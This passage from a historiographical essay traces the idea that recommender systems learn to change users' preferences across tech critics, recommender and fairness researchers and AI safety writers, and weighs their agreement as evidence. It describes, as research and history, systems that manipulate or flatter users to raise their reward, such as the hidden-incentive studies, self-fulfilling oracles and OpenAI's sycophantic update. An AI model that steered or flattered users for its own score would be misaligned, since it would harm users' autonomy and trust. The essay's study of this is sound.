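The critics shared an opponent as well as predecessors. Nicholas Negroponte, who co-founded the MIT Media Lab where Maes worked, promised people a personalized newspaper, the "Daily Me". Lanier complains that Negroponte had called agents the "unequivocal" future of computing, and reports that he thought it irresponsible to argue against them in public. Sunstein took the Daily Me as the starting point of *Republic.com*. Pariser discusses Negroponte and quotes Lanier's essay. The critics don't count as separate discoverers, because from 1995 to 2011 they were all arguing against the same man's prediction.

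Lanier offers a hint that the idea came easily to people. He says that most people outside computing found his position obvious, and that hundreds came up to him after talks, some to say he had explained a vague unease they had never heard anyone put into words. Speakers tend to remember such compliments, but if Lanier is roughly right, many people could have had the thought without reading any of these books.

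### Paperclips in 2017

The critics were borrowing from AI safety before Russell's book came out. In *The End Game of AI* (Stanford eCorner, 2017), a recorded talk at Stanford, Harris told students that companies had taken the kind of AI that beat the world's best players at chess and Go and aimed it at people's minds. He said it now played twenty steps ahead of them, choosing the video or outrageous story that would keep them on the screen.

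Harris then brought up the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that philosophers and AI safety writers use to show the danger of a badly chosen goal. Its makers tell it to produce paperclips, and it turns the whole world into them. Harris said people working on AI safety were trying to prevent something like this, but that it had "basically already happened", because a runaway AI called a news feed was steering the thoughts of two billion people.

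The page dates the talk 05-11-2017, which could mean May or November. Either way, Harris was describing social media as a runaway machine about two years before *Human Compatible*. He took the idea of the machine from AI safety and supplied the example of social media himself. The talk also hints at learned exploitation, since a system that plans twenty steps ahead presumably gives up something now for a gain later. It doesn't include the idea that the machine makes people easier to predict.

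Two science fiction writers made a similar argument that December. Ted Chiang wrote that Silicon Valley's picture of superintelligence is really "no-holds-barred capitalism", in a passage quoted in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017). Later that month, Charles Stross gave a keynote in Leipzig, *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), describing companies as old, slow AIs that already pursue their own goals. By the end of 2017, the idea that a runaway optimizer already existed was fairly common among people who read about AI, though Harris meant the news feed, while the two writers mostly meant companies.

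### What Russell had read

In note 8 of his first chapter, Russell explains which algorithms his argument about recommenders applies to, but cites no critics, recommender studies or data. In note 9 he cites Stross, Chiang and the computer scientist Daniel Hillis for the view that profit-maximizing corporations are already out-of-control artificial entities. So by August 2019, the date the publisher stamped on the page proofs, Russell had come across the critics' comparison of corporations to runaway machines and was passing it back to readers interested in AI safety.

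He also knew of social media's critics. In the notes to chapter 4 he recommends Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and *Zucked*, by the investor Roger McNamee, as recent books on surveillance and control. McNamee had worked closely with Harris, who is one of the main characters in his book.

Russell can't have got the argument from the English editions of Zuboff's and McNamee's books, because he had made it in public before either appeared. His earliest known statement of it is in an interview with the researcher Lex Fridman, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Featured in MIT Interview* (2018) announced on 9 December. The English edition of Zuboff's book came out the following January and McNamee's book in February. However, McNamee had written a long magazine article about Facebook and Harris at the start of 2018, and Russell could have seen that.

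Russell gave Fridman much the same argument as in the book, but said that a user ends up at whichever extreme or predictable point is nearest. That is a little broader than the book's version, since a predictable point needn't be extreme. He credited nobody for the idea and didn't yet restrict the argument to certain kinds of algorithm. He may have given it in an earlier lecture.

Another interview suggests that the recommender example was fairly new to Russell. In *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) asked him how to deal with the threat from advanced AI. To illustrate what happens when simple systems leave the laboratory, Russell cited the flash crash, in which trading programs wiped out more than a trillion dollars of share value in a few minutes. Social media would have illustrated the point just as well. One answer is thin evidence, but it is consistent with Russell having taken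 up the recommender example during 2018.

That was the year of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy was found to have used the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. In the same book, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Ford that the scandal might draw attention to the use of AI to influence people, which he thought dangerous for democracy. Bengio also said that fears of superintelligent machines were unrealistic, so he could worry about influence without accepting any ideas from AI safety. The news may have prompted both his concern and Russell's.

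Russell had other chances to hear the critics. He and Harris both spoke at the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2017. Russell's literary agent was John Brockman, who had pressed Maes in 1998 about companies with something to sell. In 2014 Brockman's website, Edge, published a conversation in which Lanier said that nobody could tell where recommender systems stopped measuring people and started manipulating them. Russell wrote one of the replies.

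The reply is better evidence for Russell's originality than against it. In it, Russell states a general principle without addressing the point about recommendations: a machine that maximizes an objective will often push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme value. A recommender's objective counts clicks but leaves out what happens to the user's tastes. Anyone who held that principle in 2014 could have reached the 2018 argument quickly by applying it to Facebook. Russell very likely worked out the mechanism himself, but he may have had help in choosing recommenders as the example.

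### A second route within AI safety

Russell wasn't the only AI safety writer to raise this worry. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike presented an early version of their paper on hidden incentives at a workshop in May 2019, five months before *Human Compatible* came out. In the main text of the 2020 version, Krueger and colleagues trace the general worry to Bostrom and to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would pursue similar means. They don't mention Russell's book there, and they describe hidden incentives of this kind as a previously unidentified problem.

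The paper cites Pariser for filter bubbles, and studies in which seeing a fake story made people more likely to believe it. It also credits the machine learning researcher Rich Caruana and colleagues with an earlier case of a prediction that interferes with its own data. A model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that treated them less aggressively because of the prediction would have put them in danger. The paper therefore draws on at least three literatures, and any later writer who cites it draws on them indirectly.

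| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Lanier warns that people will diminish themselves to suit software agents |
| 2001 | Sunstein publishes *Republic.com* |
| 2003 | Cosley and colleagues report that displayed predictions sway ratings; Yudkowsky and Hibbard argue about machines rewarded for human happiness |
| 2011 | Pariser describes the "you loop" |
| 2014 | Russell replies to Lanier on Edge |
| 2017 | Harris compares news feeds to a paperclip maximizer; Chaney and colleagues and Ensign and colleagues simulate feedback loops |
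| December 2018 | Russell tells Fridman that maximizing clicks means making people predictable |
| May 2019 | Krueger and colleagues present their early version |
| June 2019 | Harris tells the Senate that technology simplifies people by making them more predictable |
| October 2019 | Russell publishes *Human Compatible* |
| 2020 | Perdomo and colleagues publish their theory of performative prediction; Harris appears on the 80,000 Hours podcast |
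| 2022 | Carroll and colleagues, with Russell as a co-author, test the argument in simulation |

Ideas may also have passed from safety writers to critics. Harris was talking about predictability by June 2019, six months after Russell's interview. He may have got the idea from Russell or from Zuboff, whose theory is about selling predictions, or he may have arrived at it independently.

### People who belong to more than one group

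After 2019 the groups are hard to keep apart, because the same people turn up in several of them.

Smitha Milli's career connects AI safety and fairness research to field evidence about a platform. She did her doctorate at Berkeley under Moritz Hardt, one of the founders of the theory of performative prediction, and Anca Dragan, who works on AI alignment. Russell thanks Milli and Dragan in *Human Compatible* for contributing to its technical ideas. Milli then led the attempt to measure value on Twitter and the later audit of its ranking algorithm.

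Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whom Russell also thanks, was Russell's student and worked on machines that infer what people want. He later helped write *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. Its lead author, Jonathan Stray, is a former journalist who joined Russell's centre, and its other contributors include people who work on recommenders at large companies.

Russell and Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues that simulated preference shifts, and Russell co-wrote the 2024 paper on influenceable rewards. Both papers are careful, and they correct *Human Compatible* in places, for example by showing that a myopic system can shift preferences too. But Russell wrote the book and co-wrote both papers, so they don't count as three separate groups reaching the same conclusion.

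Among the critics, Joe Edelman worked with Harris and is generally credited with the phrase "time well spent". He later helped found an institute that tries to align AI with human values, so he has worked on both feeds and chatbots. Chaslot moved from building YouTube's recommender to criticizing it. Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on AI safety at Oxford for years, joined Ashton, Franklin and Rebecca Gorman to write *Recognising the importance of preference change*. They quote Russell's rule that a machine should maximize the realization of human preferences, and argue that aligning AI by this rule is futile unless researchers acknowledge that AI can change those preferences. They also rely heavily on Sunstein's later work on nudges and manipulation.

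80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address the world's most pressing problems, published its interview with Tristan Harris in December 2020. The show notes, by Wiblin and the producer Keiran Harris, list the DeepMind paper on degenerate feedback loops, so by then an audience interested in AI risk could find a technology critic's views and a piece of recommender research on the same page. The interview came too late to explain Tristan Harris's use of the paperclip maximizer. Wiblin also questioned him more as a skeptic than as an ally, saying that he sympathized with the conclusions of *The Social Dilemma* but was not totally convinced by its arguments.

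### Judging each pair

The six possible pairs of groups come out differently:

| Pair | Origin of the idea | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics and recommender researchers | Separate | Separate | Mostly separate |
| Critics and fairness researchers | Probably separate | Separate | Separate |
| Critics and AI safety writers | Separate in general, entangled for recommenders | Partly shared since 2017 | Separate, but thin |
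| Recommender and fairness researchers | Probably separate | Much the same | Separate |
| Recommender researchers and AI safety writers | Separate until about 2019 | Separate, then shared | Separate at first |
| Fairness researchers and AI safety writers | Probably separate | Similar, by different routes | Separate |

The critics and the recommender researchers are the clearest case of independent discovery. Lanier was worried about people's dignity. The Minnesota group ran experiments because biased ratings were an engineering problem that affected its data, and its work doesn't depend on Lanier being right. The DeepMind researchers later took the term "filter bubble" from Pariser, but they proved their own theorems.

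Within each group the evidence is less varied than it looks. Tufekci cited Chaslot's work to support her own observations of YouTube. The figure Harris gave the Senate, 15 billion recommendations for Alex Jones, appears to come from Chaslot too. If so, Tufekci and Harris both relied on Chaslot's research for this part of the case.

Chaney's team and Ensign's released their simulations within a few months of each other in 2017, so it is unlikely that either borrowed from the other. Chaney's simulation was about films or products, and Ensign's was about police patrols. Both found that software goes wrong when it treats data it has influenced as a neutral record. But the two teams had the same training, and statisticians have long known that a sample collected in a biased way gives biased answers. The teams made their observations separately, but because they applied the same statistical principle,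 their arguments were not quite independent.

Fairness researchers and AI safety writers may have independently discovered that a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace performative prediction to economists who argued about forecasts from the 1920s onward. In 2017, Armstrong and a co-author wrote about "oracles", imaginary AIs that only answer questions. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions might choose ones that make themselves come true, for example by announcing that a share price will rise. Krueger and colleagues cite that paper, which describes steering three years before Perdomo and colleagues gave the idea a general mathematical form. It starts from an imaginary machine instead of an economic forecast.

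But by 2020 the four people who wrote the first paper on performative prediction were all at Berkeley, near Russell's centre, and Milli was working in both fields, so the two groups could easily have talked. Methods also moved between the fields. Silvia Chiappa, a co-author of the DeepMind paper on feedback loops, had written about fairness by separating the causal paths through which a person's sex or race is allowed to affect a decision from those through which it is not. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* applies the same kind of analysis to a recommender, where the forbidden path runs through the user's preferences.

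The critics and the AI safety writers were the least independent pair. Yudkowsky objected to Hibbard in 2003, when social media barely existed, so the general fear of a machine that changes people in order to please them arose independently of the critics' worries about social media. But the two groups did not arrive independently at the claim about recommenders. Harris already had the safety writers' idea of such a machine in 2017, and Russell knew some of the critics' work by 2019. The paragraph in Russell's book then became a source for others. When Freitas-Groff asked other readers for evidence in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), people in his circle had been repeating the claim from the book for more than a year.

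### What a missing citation can't show

Most of these judgments depend on who cited whom, and popular books leave out many of their sources. According to Maclean's, Tufekci gave a TED talk in September 2017 about "machine-learning algorithms" built to make people click on advertisements. Russell doesn't cite her. He might never have seen the talk, or he might have seen it, forgotten it and reinvented part of it a year later, sincerely believing the idea was his own. A citation doesn't prove influence either, since researchers often add a well-known name after finishing the work.

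Nobody has published the records that would settle the matter, such as dated drafts of *Human Compatible*, Russell's lecture slides from 2017 and 2018, or the notes for Harris's Stanford talk. The most useful evidence would be a talk from before the spring of 2017 in which Russell used the recommender example, because it would show that he had the argument before Harris brought the paperclip maximizer to Stanford and before the two men spoke at the same conference.

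## What the agreement is evidence for

Groups that borrowed from one another can still be right, but their agreement is then weaker evidence. Anyone who finds the agreement impressive is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. Critics, recommender and fairness researchers, and AI safety writers all concluded that algorithms change what users want.
2. They used different methods, from personal observation to mathematical proof.
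3. They didn't copy one another.
4. The best explanation for their agreement is that the problem is real.

Some of the groups copied others, and they agree only loosely about what the problem is. How much this weakens the argument from their agreement depends on when agreement counts as evidence, a question biologists and philosophers have argued about since the 1960s.

### Agreement between false models

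Every mathematical model of a wild population leaves things out, so a biologist can't easily tell whether a result comes from nature or from the simplifications. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If the models gave similar results, he called the shared result a "robust theorem", and he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, three models all implied that species in an unpredictable environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. One model had two habitats, another had a continuous range of them, and the third followed a single gene with two variants.

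The philosopher William Wimsatt applied the idea to instruments, experiments and the senses as well as models. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he calls the procedure robustness analysis. Investigators use several independent methods, look for results that stay the same, find out where those results stop holding, and explain why. If three independent methods each have a 40% chance of misleading investigators, the chance that all three do is 0.4³, or 6.4%. But Wimsatt warned of "illusory robustness", which occurs when people wrongly assume that their methods are independent.

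Orzack and Sober (1993) objected in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* that Levins was trying to confirm theories without data. As Weisberg (2005) summarizes their argument in *Robustness Analysis*, a result that follows from several models must be true if at least one of the models is true. If all of them are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence for the result. Biologists rely on agreement between models when all their models are simplified, and therefore false, so the method seems to fail in the cases where they need it.

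Levins replied that biologists rely on observation when they choose the shared assumption and again when they test the predictions. Weisberg makes the reply more precise by treating a robust theorem as an if-then statement. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the average number of predators per prey animal is *rb*/*m*, where *r* is the prey's growth rate, *b* is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and *m* is the predators' death rate. A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so the prey increase relative to the predators. Models that limit the prey's numbers or the predators' appetite give the same result. This agreement supports the claim that *if* two species depend on each other in this way, a general pesticide will favour the prey. It doesn't show whether two particular species do depend on each other in this way, and the most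 reliable way to find out is to observe them.

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that agreement between methods can support a conclusion even if the methods aren't independent or very different, as long as they rule out rival explanations. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw grains of pollen jiggling in water. The motion might have been peculiar to that plant, so he tried others. It might have come from a vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals. The experiments were nearly identical, but in each one the particles would probably have stayed still if the rival explanation had been right. After many more such tests, physicists accepted Einstein's explanation that moving molecules in the water push the grains around.

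By this standard, at least one group's method must be able to give a different answer if a rival explanation is true. It is not enough that critics write essays and computer scientists write proofs.

### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers can show how much copying matters. Suppose the odds that the problem is real start out even, and each group raises the alarm with probability 0.8 if the problem is real and 0.4 if it isn't.

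The chance that three groups independently raise the alarm is 0.8³ = 0.512 if the problem is real and 0.4³ = 0.064 if it isn't. After all three alarms, the probability that the problem is real is therefore 0.512/(0.512 + 0.064), or about 89%. If the second and third groups merely repeat the first, their alarms add no evidence and the probability stays at 67%, the same as after one alarm. If each of them instead copies the first group half the time and otherwise judges for itself, each joins the first group's alarm with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the problem is real and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if it isn't. The probability that the problem is real is then about 77%.

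The same method can handle other weaknesses in the argument:

| What happens | Chance of this if the problem is real | Chance of this if it isn't | Probability that the problem is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent alarms | 0.512 | 0.064 | 89% |
| Three alarms, with the later two groups copying half the time | 0.648 | 0.196 | 77% |
| Three alarms, with the later two groups always copying | 0.800 | 0.400 | 67% |
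| Three alarms, with a one in five chance that a public mood alarms everyone regardless | 0.610 | 0.251 | 71% |
| Three independent alarms, while a fourth group looks and isn't worried | 0.102 | 0.038 | 73% |
| Three independent alarms, while two other groups look and aren't worried | 0.020 | 0.023 | 47% |
| Three independent alarms from groups that raise 70% of possible false alarms | 0.512 | 0.343 | 60% |

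The history of the idea suggests that the critics and the recommender researchers came to the worry independently, and that the safety writers were partly independent. If the safety writers copied half the time, the probability would be 84%. But this assumes that all three groups were worried about the same thing.

All three groups warned that recommenders influence users, but the claim that recommenders learn to exploit that influence comes mainly from the safety writers. A critic who worries about influence would probably worry just as much if no system had ever learned to exploit it, so her alarm is no evidence about exploitation. On the same invented numbers, alarm from all three groups can make influence quite likely, while the stronger claim of exploitation stays at the 67% that one group's alarm supports.

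### The mood after 2016

In 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump. Many people who disliked these results blamed social media, and some of them were researchers choosing what to work on next. A shared mood like this can lead groups to agree even if they have never read one another's work.

Adding more groups doesn't solve this problem. If there is a one in five chance that a shared mood would alarm every group, the probability that the worry is correct is 71% when three out of three groups raise the alarm, but only 59% when ten out of ten do. Ten groups judging for themselves would rarely all agree even if the worry were correct, so agreement among all ten suggests that something else is making them agree.

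The mood explanation can't account for all the warnings, since Lanier, the Minnesota group and Pariser had published theirs by 2011, before the events of 2016. In Schupbach's terms, these early warnings work like Brown's powdered minerals, because the explanation predicts that they would not exist.

However, the early warnings are mostly about influence. Harris's comparison of the news feed to a paperclip maximizer, Tufekci's articles on YouTube and Russell's statements about recommenders all date from 2017 or later. Yudkowsky's warning is much older, but it was about an imaginary machine. The mood could therefore still explain why so many people came to believe that *existing* recommenders had learned to change what users want.

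### Groups that looked and didn't worry

The argument from agreement is based only on the people who voiced the worry. The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar gap in the history of science in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), where he writes that historians usually know who made a discovery, but not how many others worked on the same problem without solving it.

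In the table, adding one unworried group lowers the probability from 89% to 73%, and adding a second lowers it to 47%. Two unworried groups can outweigh three worried ones because, with these numbers, a group is twice as likely to worry if the problem is real, but three times as likely not to worry if it isn't.

But a group's silence is evidence against the problem only if the group would probably have noticed it. An engineer who measures only clicks would not detect a change in preferences even if there was one, so her lack of concern is not evidence. Maes's optimism is better evidence, because she knew Lanier's objections. The academics who changed Facebook's and Instagram's feeds during the 2020 election provided stronger evidence, because they measured people's attitudes directly and mostly found no effect.

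Groups that looked into whether algorithms change what users want and found nothing would be hard to list completely, because they had little reason to write a book about it. A fair count would start with everyone who had the data and methods to find preference shifts, and then see how many reported them. Without that count, the warnings will look like stronger evidence than they are.

### A problem that is easy to notice

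The agreement is stronger evidence that the problem is easy to notice than that it follows from a few assumptions, happens in practice or is serious. Galbraith made the commercial version of the argument in 1958, and Lanier found that most people outside computing thought his own version obvious.

People can also easily see problems that don't exist. Merton says that scientists have occasionally arrived at the same error independently. Critics of new media have made similar complaints about one invention after another, so they may raise the alarm whether or not anything is wrong. If each group had a 70% chance of raising it when nothing was wrong, even three independent alarms would make the problem only 60% likely to be real.

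This concern applies less to the recommender researchers. The Minnesota group was running experiments to check the quality of its data, and it could easily have found that predictions had no effect.

### What follows from a few assumptions

Models can agree because they share an assumption that is wrong. Levins gives a warning example, the proposition that a species which breeds faster will have a smaller population on average. It follows from the standard equation for a population of size *x* that grows towards a limit *K*:

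d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*.

The result also follows from a quite different model with many species of predators and prey, but for the same reason. In both models, a high *r* makes the population recover faster when it is small and crash faster when it is too large, and nobody who defined *r* as a rate of growth intended it to control the crash. If outside predators also remove a fraction *p* of the animals, the population settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), which *rises* with *r*. Levins concludes that the theorem is fragile, even though two models support it.

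The prediction that feedback loops drive users' tastes to extremes is fragile in much the same way. The three recommender models that produce it use different mathematics but share the assumption that a taste tends to reinforce itself, so a fourth model with that assumption would add very little evidence.

The claim about incentives is much more robust. If a system can change its users, and the changed users would raise its score by more than it loses in changing them, then the highest-scoring policy changes them. Causal diagrams, the theorem about a user with two states of mind and the theory of performative prediction all lead to some version of this conclusion. None depends on a particular rule for how tastes develop. Levins said that the search for robust theorems is a way of finding out "how much we can get away with not knowing". Here, designers can know that an incentive to change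 tastes is possible without knowing exactly how tastes develop.

However, this theorem is nearly true by definition. One correct proof would have been enough, so agreement between several groups does little more than guard against algebra mistakes. The theorem also leaves out the difficult question of whether changing a real platform's users raises its score enough to outweigh the downsides.

### What happens in practice

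Agreement between simulations can't answer that question either. The philosopher Margherita Harris explains why in *Robustness Reexamined* (2025).

Brownian motion happened in the world, so a fact about the world could explain it. When several models predict that an intervention will end an epidemic, their agreement exists only in what she calls "model land". The intervention's real-world success can't explain that agreement unless the models are also adequate for detecting that success. She argues that Schupbach's account therefore doesn't apply when models make incompatible assumptions about the same system.

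The simulations of recommenders make incompatible assumptions. The toy news recommender and the user tampering experiment, for example, use contradictory rules for how people respond to posts, yet both systems shifted their simulated users' preferences. This agreement shows that learning algorithms can exploit very different rules, but it is not evidence that real users follow either one.

Experiments on real people don't have this problem, but they can still all fail to rule out the same alternative explanation. In the field experiments, users may have only learned about new items or accounts, without any change in their tastes. Another study of the same design would leave that possibility open. Researchers could rule it out by giving everyone equal information before measuring their tastes.

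The agreement is weakest as evidence that the problem is serious. A warning that recommenders change tastes can be correct even if the change is tiny or most people would welcome it. Physicists' agreement about atoms was so convincing partly because they agreed on a quantity. Schupbach mentions that Jean Perrin cited thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Nobody has produced a good estimate of how much a year of recommendations changes an ordinary user's tastes.

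### Merton on multiple discovery

If an idea is easy to notice, no single group deserves much credit for noticing it. Merton thought this was true of science in general, and argued in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science* that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", meaning that several people make them independently or would have done so. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's findings were unknown when he died, and other scientists rediscovered them. Merton thought that discoveries made only once were the exception and needed explaining.

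This is hard to test because, even when a discovery was made only once, anyone can say that somebody else would have made it later. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". He did offer indirect evidence, according to John Hedley Brooke in the London Review of Books. Merton pointed out that scientists care a great deal about being first, which suggests that they expect someone else to make the same discovery soon.

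Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, ran a large-scale test on 12,564 influential papers that had each displaced an earlier one, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old. They treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries, such as Alonzo Church's and Alan Turing's reformulations in the 1930s of Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof. Breakthroughs did come in multiples, but not in the pattern Merton had assumed. If discoveries averaged one discoverer each and chance alone decided the number, only about 2% would have four or more. The real distribution has a long tail, with a few predecessors each followed by a great many breakthroughs.

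Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. That may be too strong, since two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery, just as two groups can both say that algorithms change people and mean different things. But the long tail fits the history of this idea quite well. Warnings were scattered from 1995 to 2016 and became frequent once recommenders were famous and many researchers were studying them.

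Merton also held that a discovery is inevitable only if enough competent people are working on the problem, and that making a discovery doesn't guarantee anyone will use it. Nobody knows how many people is enough. A repeated discovery can be valuable because the first one was overlooked. Lanier's essay was available for decades, but it didn't lead engineers to ask whether their training procedures rewarded changing the user.

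### What AI safety work added

The general worry would clearly have existed without AI safety, since critics and recommender researchers already had it. The safety writers' best claim to originality is their analysis of incentives and its extension to systems more capable than a video recommender.

Before 2019, most people who worried about recommenders treated changes in users as a side effect of showing them engaging material, or blamed the companies. Safety researchers distinguished a system's influence on users from its incentive to use that influence, and asked which learning algorithms would act on the incentive. Some of their answers are not obvious from the statement that algorithms change what people want. For example, Krueger and colleagues found that training a system only on immediate results doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

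The case against giving safety researchers much credit is that researchers working on performative prediction were about to reach the same conclusion. Perdomo and colleagues published their theory in 2020, a year after the early version of Krueger's paper. Their formula rewards steering as well as learning, so it already contains the incentive Russell described, in a more general form. Jiang and colleagues were also close, since one of their simulated recommenders gained clicks by choosing items because they would change the user.

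Still, researchers studying performative prediction might have taken some time to reach the rest. The original paper mainly studied ordinary retraining, which doesn't seek out the gains from steering, so someone still had to ask what happens when a company also selects among models. Under the theory, a model that steers people successfully also counts as an improvement. A researcher needs some reason to care about what those people wanted beforehand to see this as a failure. Hardt and colleagues found one in market power, but they left open whether the users would object.

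AI safety probably brought the incentive analysis forward by a few years. Dean and Morgenstern's paper is a small piece of evidence for this. They work on recommenders and could have written about preference shifts without any help, but they cited safety researchers' warnings. Evidence that other researchers described the same incentive around 2020 without having read any safety work would count against this estimate. People near Russell's centre at Berkeley are poor test cases, since they could have heard the idea in conversation.

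Extending the worry to more capable systems is harder to credit to anyone but the safety writers. Fairness researchers mostly studied predictions about loans, crime and search results, and critics mostly studied products that already existed. Russell extended the worry in 2019, and Williams and colleagues tested it on chatbots in 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI's sycophantic update showed millions of people a milder version of the problem, so others would have started working on it by then. The safety writers' lead was therefore at most about six years.

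Identifying a problem early only helps if somebody acts on it. OpenAI employed many people who knew the safety literature, yet it still trained on users' approval and released the sycophantic update. This fits Merton's view that a discovery often has to be made several times before it has any effect. He also thought that a scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries. Russell's role was smaller than that, and partly one of publicity. *Human Compatible* brought the incentive argument to readers who would never have read a paper on causal diagrams, along with the unproven claim that recommenders had already learned to exploit their users.
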